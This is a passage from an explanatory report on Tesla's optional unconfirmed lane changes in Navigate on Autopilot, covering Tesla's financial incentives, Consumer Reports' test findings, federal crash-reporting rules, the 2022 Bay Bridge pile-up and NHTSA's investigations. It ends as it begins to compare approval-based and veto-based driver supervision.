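Tesla called the new version "more seamless". It wrote that customers found highway driving with Navigate on Autopilot "more relaxing, enjoyable and fun" and that the feature helped them on unfamiliar routes, but these comments were about the feature in general. Tesla also said it had heard "overwhelmingly" from Early Access members that they liked using the version without confirmation on road trips and commutes. It published no survey, and people who volunteer to test Tesla's software are likely to be enthusiasts.

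The demand was still almost certainly real. Confirming a lane change nine times an hour is tedious, particularly for a driver who agrees with nearly every suggestion. Tesla had advertised lane changes without driver input in 2016, and some owners had been waiting more than two years for a feature they had already bought. Owners who wanted to keep confirmation lost nothing. But the people in the next lane had no say, so the safety evidence matters even if every customer was happy.

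Tesla could also have argued that dropping the confirmation would make driving safer. A Model 3 driver who has to answer suggestions must look for them on the centre touchscreen, so fewer suggestions could mean fewer glances away from the road. Tesla didn't make this argument in its announcement, where it argued that the new version was more pleasant and about as safe.

### What Tesla stood to gain

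Tesla also sold Navigate on Autopilot, at first as part of Enhanced Autopilot. By the time of the investor event, new buyers got it with Full Self-Driving, which cost $5,000, or $7,000 after delivery, according to The Verge Today. Buyers who already had Enhanced Autopilot kept the feature and also received the new option. The repackaging made a highway feature that needed supervision central to a product whose name implied that the car could drive itself. Letting the car change lanes by itself made the feature seem closer to what the name implied.

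In its letter to shareholders for the first quarter of 2019, Tesla (2019) wrote that more buyers were choosing its Autopilot options "as this suite of features improves". The company was saying that better features helped sell the software. The quarter ended three days before the general release, so the sentence can't refer to later sales.

Accounting rules gave Tesla another reason to deliver features. When a customer pays for unfinished software, the company can't yet report all of the payment as revenue. It records the rest as deferred revenue until it delivers what it sold. Tesla (2018) stated in its annual report that it recognised revenue from Autopilot and full self-driving features "when functionality is delivered to the customer". At the end of 2018, it had $882.8 million of deferred revenue in the category that included these features, up from $475.9 million at the start of the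 year. It expected to recognise $326.7 million of this balance within 12 months.

Those sums also cover access to Tesla's charging network, internet connectivity and software updates, so they overstate the revenue tied to Autopilot. Later in the year, Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) gave a narrower figure of nearly $500 million in deferred revenue for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which the company expected to recognise gradually. None of these figures shows how much revenue, if any, depended on unconfirmed lane changes. Recognising deferred revenue would have improved Tesla's reported results but brought in no new cash, because customers had already paid.

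Cash was the more urgent problem. Tesla lost $702 million in the first quarter of 2019, and its cash fell from $3.7 billion to $2.2 billion, mainly because it repaid a $920 million bond. Deliveries of the Model S and Model X dropped to 12,100, about half the usual number.

### The pitch to investors

Martin Viecha, Tesla's head of investor relations, opened the April event by explaining how it came about (Tesla, 2019). He said that while preparing for the January earnings call, he told Musk and other executives that the biggest gap he saw between the company's real position and outsiders' perception of it concerned autonomous driving. On that call, Musk claimed full self-driving on highways and announced the end of mandatory confirmation.

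At the event, Musk promised robotaxis, cars that would carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and said the first would be operating in 2020. Reisinger (2019) reported in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* that each would make about $30,000 a year in gross profit, shared between Tesla and the owner. A robotaxi has no driver to approve its lane changes, so Tesla had to drop confirmation at some point if it wanted to build one. Doing so also let Bowers show investors a feature that customers already had.

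The presentation seems to have blurred the difference between the two products. Reisinger wrote that a software update would let Teslas drive without human intervention by turning on "the feature, called Navigate on Autopilot". Owners had been using that feature for six months and had always had to supervise it. PAVE, the public-education coalition, posted a criticism during the event without naming Musk. It said that using inaccurate terms for cars already on sale damaged public discussion and was "potentially unsafe", according to The Verge Today.

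Ten days after the event, Tesla announced that it would raise money by selling shares and $1.35 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. Tesla's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2019), dated 2 May, said the money would strengthen its balance sheet and serve general corporate purposes. Bloomberg News' *Tesla Plans to Raise $2 Billion From Stock, Bond Offerings* noted that Musk had said several times in 2018 that Tesla would no longer need to raise capital, and attributed the reversal to the fall in deliveries and the bond repayment. Tesla increased the offering a day later. By 7 May it had sold about $860 million in shares and $1.84 billion in notes, according to Electrek (2019). Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 2Q* (2019) gives the net proceeds as $2.4 billion.

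Tesla's shares fell 3.9% to $262.75 on the day of the investor event, so if the company meant the event to lift its share price before the sale, it didn't succeed. On 30 April, after Tesla had reported its quarterly loss, the shares stood at $238.69.

Tesla said that customers wanted the change and that better features helped sell its software. Its head of investor relations had told executives that investors underestimated the company's work on autonomy, and Tesla needed capital that spring. Tesla may have hurried the release to impress investors. This is a guess, but it fits the dates and would help explain why the company settled for so little testing.

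But the cash shortage of 2019 can't explain why Tesla wanted to drop confirmation, because the company had planned unconfirmed lane changes since 2016 and promised customers the option in October 2018. At most, it could explain why Tesla dropped confirmation after half a million miles of testing instead of ten million.

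## What did Consumer Reports find?

Consumer Reports called the latest version of Navigate on Autopilot "far less competent than a human driver" in *Tesla’s Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention*, published on 22 May 2019, seven weeks after Tesla began letting US owners turn confirmation off. Its testers had seen the car cut off other vehicles, pull out in front of faster traffic, pass on the right where Connecticut law forbids it and stay in the passing lane. They also found it harder to supervise the lane changes than to make their own. Consumer Reports gave no mileage or count of failures, so the comparison with a human driver is the opinion of professional testers, not a measured rate.

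### The test

Consumer Reports used its own Model 3. It sent several drivers onto the highways around its Connecticut test centre, according to an Ars Technica report that forum user CyberPanda reposted. The car had the software that Tesla sent out in April and early May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tesla’s latest Autopilot feature raises serious safety concerns* (2019).

The testers drove the car with confirmation and lane-change warnings turned off, the combination that gave the driver the least notice. They could cancel a lane change by holding the steering wheel in place, at least if they were already holding it when the car began to turn.

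### Cutting off other cars

Testers reported that the car cut off other drivers, sometimes by moving over too close in front of a car in the next lane and sometimes by pulling out in front of one that was further back but going much faster. Jake Fisher, who runs auto testing at Consumer Reports, said the system didn't seem to sense a fast-approaching car "until it's relatively close", as quoted in Slashdot's *Tesla's New Automatic Lane-Changing Is Much Worse Than a Human Driver*.

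Suppose the Tesla catches up to a truck while a car is approaching fast from far back in the left lane. A driver who checks the mirror sees the car and waits for it to pass. The Tesla detects the lane as clear and moves over, and the other driver has to brake.

Tesla had claimed that its three rearward-facing cameras could detect fast-approaching objects better than the average driver, but the testers found the opposite. This fits the sensors' limits, since the car had only its cameras to detect traffic coming from far behind. But the testers could only watch what the car did, so they couldn't tell whether the cameras had missed an approaching car or the software had misjudged its speed.

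This fault is a particular problem for a driver who has to veto lane changes, because the car can't warn about an approaching vehicle it hasn't detected. The driver has to spot the vehicle unaided and then cancel the lane change in the time left.

The car also tended to avoid merging in heavy traffic, and when it did merge, it often braked immediately. Fisher called this "a rude surprise to the vehicle you cut off". Autoblog (2019) said the car was braking to make room between itself and the vehicle in front. If so, the cruise control was probably restoring its normal following distance after the car had moved into a small gap. The driver behind lost much of their stopping distance just before the car ahead slowed down.

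Fisher's other complaint was that the car was "incredibly nearsighted". Judging from its behaviour, he said it didn't appear to react to brake lights or turn signals and couldn't anticipate what other drivers would do. People use these lights to predict traffic a few seconds ahead. If the cars in the left lane are braking, there is little point in moving into it to overtake, and a car signalling from the far lane may be about to take the same gap. A system that responds only once another car has changed speed or position will react later than an attentive driver.

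### Passing on the right

Several testers saw the car start to pass on the right on a divided highway with only two lanes each way. A Connecticut law enforcement official told Consumer Reports that this was an "improper pass" that could get the driver a ticket. The car also repeatedly failed to return to the right lane after overtaking on the left. Engadget reported that officials considered both behaviors illegal, while the Associated Press story in The Western Journal cited an official only on passing on the right.

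The law supports that judgement, with an exception. Under *Section 14-233* of the Connecticut General Statutes (2019), drivers on a limited-access highway may pass on the right if there are three or more lanes in their direction, or if traffic in the adjoining lanes has stopped or slowed. A pass on the right with only two lanes could therefore be legal in a traffic jam. The published descriptions of the test don't report the traffic conditions at each pass, so the passes can't be checked individually.

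The left-lane rule is simpler. Connecticut's transport department tells drivers in its *Pass Left, Drive Right* campaign to move back to the right as soon as it is safe. According to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Dept of Transportation Launches Campaign*, the state has since clarified that this applies to every multi-lane limited-access highway and, from October 2026, strengthened enforcement, with a possible $88 fine. That the state had to clarify the rule suggests its scope was less obvious in 2019.

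These are smaller offences than cutting somebody off, and many people commit them. One Slashdot reader pointed out that Virginia allows passing on the right on roads with two or more lanes in each direction. But the two habits combine badly, because a slow driver in the left lane is supposed to move right, and a Tesla overtaking on the right may be in the way.

They also raise a question about responsibility, because the driver would have received the ticket for a pass the software chose. With confirmation on, a driver who knew the local rules could ignore the suggestion.

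### Harder than changing lanes

Klein (2019) reports in *Tesla’s Navigate on Autopilot ‘Raises Serious Safety Concerns,’ Consumer Reports Says* that every tester had to cancel lane changes or intervene to avoid cutting somebody off or causing an accident. "Monitoring the system is much harder than just changing lanes yourself," said Fisher, who compared it to "monitoring a kid behind the wheel for the very first time".

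Lane changes without confirmation can demand more of the driver, even though the car does more of the work. Drivers who change lanes themselves need to know whether the next lane is free only when they want to move into it, but if the car may move over at any moment, they need to know all the time. They also have to guess what the car is about to do and whether it has detected the same traffic they have. Confirmation removes most of this burden because a driver who isn't sure can withhold it, and the car will stay in its lane.

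SlashGear's *Consumer Reports Is Mad At Tesla Autopilot. Again* adds that an owner has to enable unconfirmed lane changes only once. After that, the car gives no reminder that it may change lanes by itself. An owner might forget the setting after a couple of months, and someone borrowing the car might not know about it.

Fisher was describing how the task felt to his staff and gave no measurement of workload, such as how often drivers checked their mirrors with and without the feature. The testers were also looking for faults, which is more tiring than an ordinary commute. An owner who relaxed and trusted the car would find the same lane changes easier to tolerate, even though they would be no safer.

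### The demand for evidence before sale

David Friedman, the organisation's vice president of advocacy, said carmakers should have to give the public "validated evidence" that such systems are safe before selling them. He wanted that evidence backed by rigorous simulations, track tests and tests on real roads with safety drivers, whose job is to supervise an unfinished system and take over when it fails.

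Tesla had left part of its testing to customers and published only its conclusion. Friedman demanded that Tesla publish its evidence before selling the feature, in enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

Consumer Reports also wanted Tesla to add an effective way to make sure drivers stay alert and ready to take over. It rated Cadillac's Super Cruise highest on this. CNN explained that General Motors, which makes Cadillacs, used a camera to check that the driver's face and eyes were turned towards the road. Unlike Tesla's check for hands on the wheel, the camera should catch a driver looking at a phone.

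Consumer Reports had expressed these views publicly before it published the test. On the day after Tesla's investor event in April, CollisionWeek (2019) reported its call for Tesla to prove its safety claims and "stop using the public as guinea pigs". This earlier criticism is a reason to want counts of the faults, but it gives little reason to doubt the testers' report that a car braked behind them.

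### How much the test can show

Digital Trends' *Don’t trust Tesla’s new autonomous lane-changing feature, Consumer Reports warns* (2019) noted the main weakness of the findings, which was that Consumer Reports didn't say how many miles its testers had driven, or whether the faults appeared at every lane change or only in certain situations. In the long passages that Slashdot reprinted, the testers say that faults happened "often" but give no figures.

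Consumer Reports also did not measure human drivers for comparison, so "far less competent than a human driver" might mean worse than a trained tester, the average motorist or a careful person on a good day. Several Slashdot readers joked that human drivers also cut people off and pass on the right. The test covered one model, one software version and the roads around one test centre. Consumer Reports' summary mentions no crash, so the test provides no estimate of how often the feature would cause one.

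Even so, a small test can reveal a common fault. Tesla's figures imply about one lane change every 7.3 miles. If the testers drove 10,000 miles, or about 200 miles a day for the seven weeks since the release, they would have seen about 1,370 lane changes. Suppose only three of those were bad, which is a low guess given that several testers reported frequent problems.

| Distance driven | Lane changes | Share that were bad, if there were three |
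|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 137 | 1 in 46 |
| 3,000 miles | 411 | 1 in 137 |
| 10,000 miles | 1,370 | 1 in 457 |

If only one lane change in 10,000 were bad, the chance of seeing three or more bad ones in 10,000 miles would be about 0.04%. This assumes that the faults occur independently, which they may not, because several testers could have met the same fault at the same awkward junction. Still, the software's poor choices were very unlikely to be as rare as a 99.999% success rate implies, although Tesla's published count would be compatible with that rate.

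Consumer Reports' findings are compatible with Tesla's count of 9 million successful lane changes. Tesla could have counted a lane change as successful if the car ended up safely in the next lane, even if another driver had to brake hard.

In the Los Angeles Times column *Tesla's new Autopilot feature is dumber than human drivers*, Michael Hiltzik objected to Tesla's argument on statistical grounds. US roads see about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so 66 million miles are far too few to compare death rates. He cited a RAND Corporation estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show with near certainty that driverless cars cut deaths by 20%. That standard is right for claims about deaths but much too strict for testing whether a car detects traffic far enough behind it before changing lanes, which is why a few testers could learn something useful in a few weeks.

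### The replies

Tesla told Consumer Reports that Navigate on Autopilot used map data, fleet data and the car's sensors. It added that drivers must remain in control at all times, "including safely executing lane changes", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Navigate on Autopilot gets poor review from Consumer Reports*. It also cited the test miles and safety claim from its April announcement. Tesla told CNN that drivers had safely covered millions of miles with the feature and that updates would improve it.

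In these replies Tesla didn't dispute any particular fault. It was right about who is responsible in a Level 2 system, but that didn't answer the complaint. The testers had remained in control, and they objected to how often they had to intervene to stop the car from doing something unsafe.

Electrek offered a better defence. Its writer had driven several hundred miles with the feature and agreed with many of the criticisms, but thought that calling it "less competent than a human driver" missed the point, since a driver-assistance system doesn't have to match a human. He rarely had to intervene, felt that the feature reduced his workload and said it had twice kept him from missing an exit. He saw no safety risk for an attentive driver, with the major exception of "clear bugs like suggesting a lane change into oncoming traffic".

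He most often intervened to return to the right lane sooner after passing, because the car waited until it was well ahead of the vehicle it had overtaken. He had noticed one of the same faults and suggested a harmless cause for it.

Electrek's "rarely" and the testers' "often" may describe similar performance. A driver would see around 70 lane changes in 500 miles. If one in 50 was bad, that driver would step in only once or twice and remember the trip as pleasant. A professional tester would say that a car that cut somebody off every few hundred miles drove poorly, and both judgments would be right. Heavier traffic around the test centre could also explain some of the difference.

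The disagreement about safety is harder to settle. Electrek's defence, like Tesla's, depends on the Tesla's driver being attentive, but a driver who has to brake when the Tesla pulls out can't choose who is supervising it.

### The clarification

Consumer Reports clarified its position on Twitter on 23 May, the day after it published the test. According to Teslarati's *Consumer Reports’ points against Tesla’s Navigate on Autopilot were misunderstood*, Fisher wrote that the criticism concerned only the new option to switch off the confirmation and the alert, not the feature as a whole. He agreed that several headlines had been inaccurate and said he still considered Tesla's driver assistance more capable than its competitors'.

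Teslarati blamed the press for the misunderstanding. Consumer Reports was also partly to blame, because its own summary called the latest version of Navigate on Autopilot "far less competent" without mentioning the confirmation setting in that sentence. Digital Trends had to remind its readers that confirmation was still on by default.

Fisher also went on CNBC that day. InsideEVs' *Consumer Reports On Tesla Autopilot* complained that the interview made matters worse because it spent little time on the setting and a lot on the reliability of Tesla's cars.

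The clarification narrows the finding, because owners who left confirmation on weren't using the version that Fisher had called harder to supervise. But the setting mainly determines whether the driver has to act to accept a lane change or to stop it. Unless Tesla used different software to judge traffic in the two modes, which nothing it published suggests, the car would have proposed the same bad lane changes to owners with confirmation on, who could decline them by doing nothing.

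### The same faults in November 2018

Consumer Reports had already seen the system propose bad lane changes. Soon after the first release, it tried the version that required drivers to confirm lane changes, using its Model S near Colchester, Connecticut. *Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot Shows the Promise and Problems of Self-Driving Cars* called the system technologically impressive but raised serious concerns about how it behaved, especially in heavy traffic.

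An InsideEVs article, *Tesla Navigate On Autopilot requires improvement to be better than drivers*, summarised the faults. The car sometimes tried to change lanes when a faster vehicle was coming up alongside and would have had to brake. It also stayed in the left lane after overtaking, and without the driver's help it would have been "the world’s worst left-lane hog".

The testers also described a bad exit. Shortly before the car had to leave a congested highway, it recommended passing a slow truck that most drivers would have stayed behind for the short remaining distance. The Tesla moved left but couldn't complete the pass in the heavy traffic, so it slowed down considerably to get back behind the truck and into the exit lane, holding up the cars behind it. "It was able to execute the exit, but it wasn’t pretty," Fisher said. Driver confirmation didn't prevent this, because a driver can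 check that the next lane is clear and approve the change without realising that there won't be room to come back.

Tesla replied that the system accounts for the speed of both lanes, how crowded the next lane is and how much time remains before the next turn on the route. A spokesperson said it might bring the car to a complete stop in "unlikely" situations. Tesla also promised that, with updates, the three rear-facing cameras would detect fast-approaching objects better than the average driver and, as Green Car Reports noted, the car would return to its previous lane after passing.

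Five months later, in April, Tesla released the version that didn't need confirmation, and the May test found both faults still there. This is probably the most damaging result in the series. In November, drivers had to confirm a suggestion before the car changed lanes, and Tesla knew from the review that some suggestions were bad. It still had not fixed the faults when it let drivers turn off confirmation. Tesla may have made bad suggestions rarer by then, but without counts from either test, nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

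### September 2020 and later

Consumer Reports tested the feature again as part of a review of the whole Full Self-Driving package, which then cost $8,000. A forum user, TruckElectric, posted the text of the review. The testers drove at various times of day, in varied weather and in many places, with software version 2020.24.6.4 on Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 3.

In 2019, Consumer Reports blamed some of the car's limits on its hardware. Shiv Patel, an analyst at ABI Research, told Consumer Reports that the hardware lacked the computing power for full self-driving, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s Autopilot Slammed by Consumer Reports* (2019). Tesla was promising a chip that would process data about ten times as fast. The car tested in 2020 had the new computer, but the testers still found Navigate on Autopilot "far from consistent".

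On one drive, the car missed its exit and left the tester in a carpool lane with no passengers. On another, the system suddenly switched off in heavy traffic as the car approached an on-ramp, when the driver needed to concentrate on the road. It also occasionally stayed in the passing lane for long periods.

The table compares the three tests. A dash means the published accounts mention no such finding, which doesn't prove that the car behaved well.

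| | November 2018 | May 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | Confirmed | Unconfirmed | Setting not specified for each drive |
| Faster traffic from behind | Proposed changes that would cut it off | Often cut it off | – |
| After overtaking | Stayed in the left lane | Repeatedly failed to move back | Occasionally stayed for long periods |
| Passing on the right | – | Several testers saw it | – |
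| Exits | Tried to pass a truck too late | – | Ignored one exit |
| Heavy traffic | Struggled | Hesitated, then braked after merging | Switched itself off once |

The best sign of progress is that the 2020 review contains no complaint about the system pulling out in front of fast cars. This is weak evidence, because Tesla may have improved how the system handles traffic from behind, but the testers may also have left the fault out of a review that covered six features. The change from "repeatedly" to "occasionally" for the passing lane is even weaker evidence.

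Auto Lane Change, in which the driver decides when to move, worked as advertised in the same review. The car did worse when it also had to choose the lane, the exit and when to change lanes, which suggests that steering wasn't the problem by 2020.

Fisher still disapproved of unconfirmed lane changes. He called the setting that turns off confirmations and warnings "worrying, if not downright dangerous", because an unexpected and unsafe lane change at highway speed could startle the driver. His colleague Kelly Funkhouser thought Tesla should focus on monitoring drivers instead of adding features. Tesla didn't respond to repeated requests for comment.

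In all three tests, the car failed to return to its lane after passing, as Tesla had promised in 2018 that it would. Tesla eventually added the *Exit Passing Lane* setting, which, as Teslarati reported, lets the driver choose whether the car leaves the passing lane or stays there. This gives drivers more control, but staying in the passing lane could earn them a ticket in Connecticut.

Consumer Reports updated its review in May 2021, when the package cost $10,000, and still found it inconsistent and unpredictable, according to Benzinga's *Consumer Reports Slams Tesla's Full-Self Driving Capability*.

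Consumer Reports' large 2023 comparison, *Ford's BlueCruise Remains CR's Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System*, doesn't continue the series, because the testers left out automatic lane changes. They ran 40 tests on each of 17 systems, and Tesla's Autopilot came eighth with 61 points out of 100. It scored 9 out of 10 for steering and speed control but only 3 out of 10 for keeping the driver engaged. On the highway, the car first sounded an alert after about 30 seconds without hands on the wheel. The low engagement score is relevant to lane changes because Tesla had made the driver's veto the only human check on them four years earlier, and drivers must be paying attention to use it.

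## What do crash records show about automatic lane changes?

No public US record clearly links a crash to a lane change that Navigate on Autopilot made without the driver's confirmation. The closest case is an eight-car pile-up on the San Francisco Bay Bridge in November 2022, when a Tesla moved into the left lane and slowed sharply. Published accounts of the official records don't establish whether the car or the driver began that lane change. Consumer Reports' testers had seen the car cut off other drivers. Some of those encounters on public roads may have ended in crashes, but the federal reporting system isn't designed to identify them.

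### Which crashes carmakers must report

When Tesla made confirmation optional in April 2019, carmakers had no standing duty to report crashes involving driver assistance to the government. NHTSA began requiring these reports in June 2021, under an order it has since amended three times. Teslas had therefore been able to change lanes without confirmation for more than two years before the federal government began systematically recording such crashes.

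The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. A company has five days from learning of a crash to report it if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The crash must also have done at least one of these things:

- killed somebody
- sent somebody to hospital
- involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being struck
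- set off an air bag.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires companies to report crashes that cause only property damage if the vehicle has a Level 3 or higher system, but not if it has a Level 2 system such as Navigate on Autopilot. The order therefore probably misses many of the milder crashes that a bad lane change would cause, such as a Tesla scraping another car.

The order counts a car as involved if its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's crash, even if nothing touched the car. If a Tesla pulls out and the driver behind swerves into a barrier, Tesla is supposed to report that. But the company has to hear about the crash first, and it may not if its own car drove on undamaged.

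Crash reports define "engaged" broadly. The term covers a failed attempt to switch the system on, and any use of the system in the 30 seconds before a crash. At 65 mph, a car travels more than half a mile in that time. A driver could switch Autosteer off, change lanes by hand and hit somebody within those 30 seconds, and the report would still list the system as engaged.

### What the public data leave out

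NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the published data, defines the fields, which use two categories of automation. Advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) cover Levels 1 and 2, and automated driving systems (ADS) cover Level 3 and above.

| Question about a crash | What the public data contain |
|---|---|
| Which Tesla feature was on? | "ADAS", which covers Autosteer, Navigate on Autopilot and FSD alike |
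| Which software version was running? | A field that the company can ask to keep confidential |
| Was the car changing lanes? | "Changing Lanes" is one option for the car's movement before the crash |
| Did the car or the driver start the lane change? | No field |
| Had the owner turned confirmation off? | No field |

Each report comes with a written narrative that could contain the answers to the last two questions. However, the company can claim that parts of the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for are confidential. This information is redacted from the public version as soon as the company makes the claim, even if NHTSA has not ruled on it.

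Redactions in Tesla's crash filings still limit what outsiders can learn. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, reported that Tesla's filing on a fatal Missouri crash confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but contained redactions. Two months later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, could identify the system only as either Autopilot or FSD. No published information links any of these crashes to an automatic lane change.

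### The Bay Bridge pile-up

On 24 November 2022, a 2021 Model S was travelling at about 55 mph on the Bay Bridge near Treasure Island when it moved into the far left lane and braked to about 20 mph. Jalopnik's *Tesla In Full-Self Driving Mode Caused 8 Car Pile-Up On Bay Bridge* (2022) gives these speeds, citing the police report. Eight vehicles crashed, and nine people were treated for minor injuries, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla 'full self-driving' triggered 8-car crash on Bay Bridge, driver tells police* (2022).

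The Intercept (2023) obtained surveillance footage of the crash through a public records request, and the footage shows the lane change and abrupt braking. The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving when the car's "left signal activated" and its "brakes activated", and that the car slowed as it moved left.

The California Highway Patrol called the Tesla's maneuver in an eight-vehicle crash on the Bay Bridge an unsafe lane change but could not determine whether the software was operating, according to KTVU's *Tesla driver blames self-driving mode for 8-vehicle crash on Bay Bridge*. The driver had an obvious reason to blame the car, but his account may still be true.

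Notebookcheck's *Government investigation finds Tesla FSD was indeed engaged* reported that federal findings showed the test version of FSD was active. If those findings came from the crash-report data, they could show only that some Level 2 system had been engaged within 30 seconds of the crash, because the published data don't name the product.

Even if the driver had turned on FSD, Navigate on Autopilot may have been choosing the lanes. In November 2022, cars with the FSD test software generally went back to Navigate on Autopilot on highways. Tesla didn't extend its newer city-driving software to highways for ordinary owners until 2023. The Bay Bridge could therefore be the crash that critics of unconfirmed lane changes had feared, but at least three explanations fit the footage:

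- The car chose the lane change and made it without asking.
- The car proposed it and the driver confirmed it with the stalk.
- The driver started it, either with the turn signal or by steering.

The footage would look much the same in each case. Tesla's logs should show which one occurred, but the published accounts don't include that part of the logs or show whether confirmation was on. NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, a detailed study of a single crash. InsideEVs counted it among 41 such investigations involving Autopilot or FSD. By June 2026, NHTSA had opened nearly 50 involving Teslas with driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

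The braking was probably more dangerous than the lane change. Once the Tesla had slowed to 20 mph, a car 30 metres behind and still doing 55 would have reached it in about two seconds. Requiring confirmation would have let the driver refuse the lane change, but it wouldn't have stopped the car from braking afterwards. So even if the software chose the lane, confirmation might not have prevented the crash.

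### A fatal crash at an exit

The NTSB documented a crash at a highway exit in detail, but it happened in March 2018, seven months before Navigate on Autopilot came out. A Model X with Autosteer on was approaching a left-hand carpool exit on US 101 in Mountain View, California. The car steered left into the paved triangle between the highway and the exit, accelerated to about 71 mph and hit a concrete barrier, killing the driver.

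The car began steering left seven seconds before the impact. It detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the last minute, but not in the final six seconds. The NTSB concluded that he relied too heavily on Autopilot and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers contributed to the crash.

The Mountain View crash involved a steering error by the car rather than an automatic lane change. It is still relevant because Tesla later allowed lane changes without confirmation only if the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The car detected the Mountain View driver's hands for more than half of the last minute before the crash, yet he did not correct an error that lasted seven seconds.

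### The 2023 recall

NHTSA opened a broad investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The stated defect was that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall through a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver's attention. The update left confirmation of lane changes optional.

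When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how much Autopilot let them do. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The investigators had examined 956 crashes and analyzed 467 of them in detail:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
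| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched Autosteer off | 111 |

NHTSA's investigators did not list lane changes as a category. That is mildly reassuring, since a very common problem would probably have stood out among several hundred crashes. But they excluded the other 489 crashes for reasons that included missing data and another driver being at fault. If a Tesla cuts in and the car behind hits it, police may well blame the driver behind, so some lane-change crashes could be among the excluded ones.

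The findings about attention are more relevant to lane changes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. A driver who misses a stopped vehicle ahead for that long is unlikely to notice a car approaching from behind in the next lane. NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another in the same month to check whether the recall had worked.

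### The investigation into FSD and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating whether FSD breaks traffic laws, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) names running red lights and entering opposing lanes as the main concerns. It lists two kinds of lane violation:

| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash-order reports | Media reports |
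|---|---|---|---|
| Entering opposing lanes, crossing double yellow lines or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane meant for going straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints allege more than one violation, so the rows can't be added together. Most of the behavior occurred at intersections, which Navigate on Autopilot was not designed to handle. The allegations therefore can't be used to estimate how often the older feature chose a bad lane on a divided highway.

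Crash records bear directly on whether a driver can stop an automatic lane change in time. Some incidents appeared to involve FSD moving into an opposing lane "with little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene". NHTSA is assessing whether drivers had warning and enough time to respond. Tesla's usual answer, that the driver remains responsible, would be much weaker if an attentive driver could not have reacted in time.

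By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints and 14 crash-order reports covering all the alleged violations. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla for much of what the public crash data lack. For each crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including the software's target lane, any turn signal the software switched on, and the driver's attention status and use of the steering and pedals. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. With those records, investigators should usually be able to tell whether the driver or the software started a lane change.

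In the letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with FSD engaged. It gave Tesla until 23 February to answer (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records another partial extension, granted three days before that deadline. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations.

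The investigation appears to have still been at its preliminary stage in early December 2026, with no published finding of a defect. In March, NHTSA advanced a different FSD investigation, into glare and other conditions that impair the cameras' view, to the stage that typically precedes a recall.

### Why a low crash count proves little

A bad lane change becomes a crash only if the Tesla's driver fails to stop it and the other driver fails to avoid it. The number of crashes therefore depends on two people as well as the software. In this invented example, each version of the software makes 100 million unconfirmed lane changes:

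| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous lane changes | 10,000 (1 in 10,000) | 100,000 (1 in 1,000) |
| Share that the Tesla's driver fails to stop | 1% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous lane changes that go ahead | 100 | 100 |
| Share of those that the other driver fails to avoid | 1% | 1% |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |

Version B's software is ten times worse, but the crash counts are equal because its drivers are more alert. If those drivers relaxed until they missed 1% of the dangerous lane changes, Version B would cause ten crashes with no change to the software.

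A high crash count would also be hard to interpret, because the federal data don't include the number of lane changes or miles driven. Twenty crashes in a million lane changes would be alarming, but twenty in a billion might be better than human drivers do on their own. At the average rate of its first five months, Navigate on Autopilot made a million lane changes in less than three weeks. Tesla has since published a count of lane changes for FSD (Supervised), but crashes can't be reliably matched to it because the public reports have no separate field for FSD.

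Federal crash data can't confirm or refute the claim that Tesla's first lane changes without driver confirmation caused no accidents, because the order requiring crash reports came too late to cover them.

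## What changes when the driver vetoes instead of confirming?

If a driver is looking at a phone, the car stays in its lane when Tesla's confirmation setting is on but can change lanes when it is off. The added danger depends on how often drivers are distracted and how carefully they check traffic before confirming, and crash records contain neither. Researchers have studied the same choice in aviation for decades and found problems with both roles. Pilots approve actions they should refuse, and air traffic controllers struggle to decide when to step in. No published experiment appears to compare drivers of the same car with Tesla's confirmation setting on and off, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

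### Consent and exception

Researchers who study how people work with machines call requiring confirmation "management by consent," meaning that the automation may act only after a person agrees. Under "management by exception," it acts unless a person stops it.

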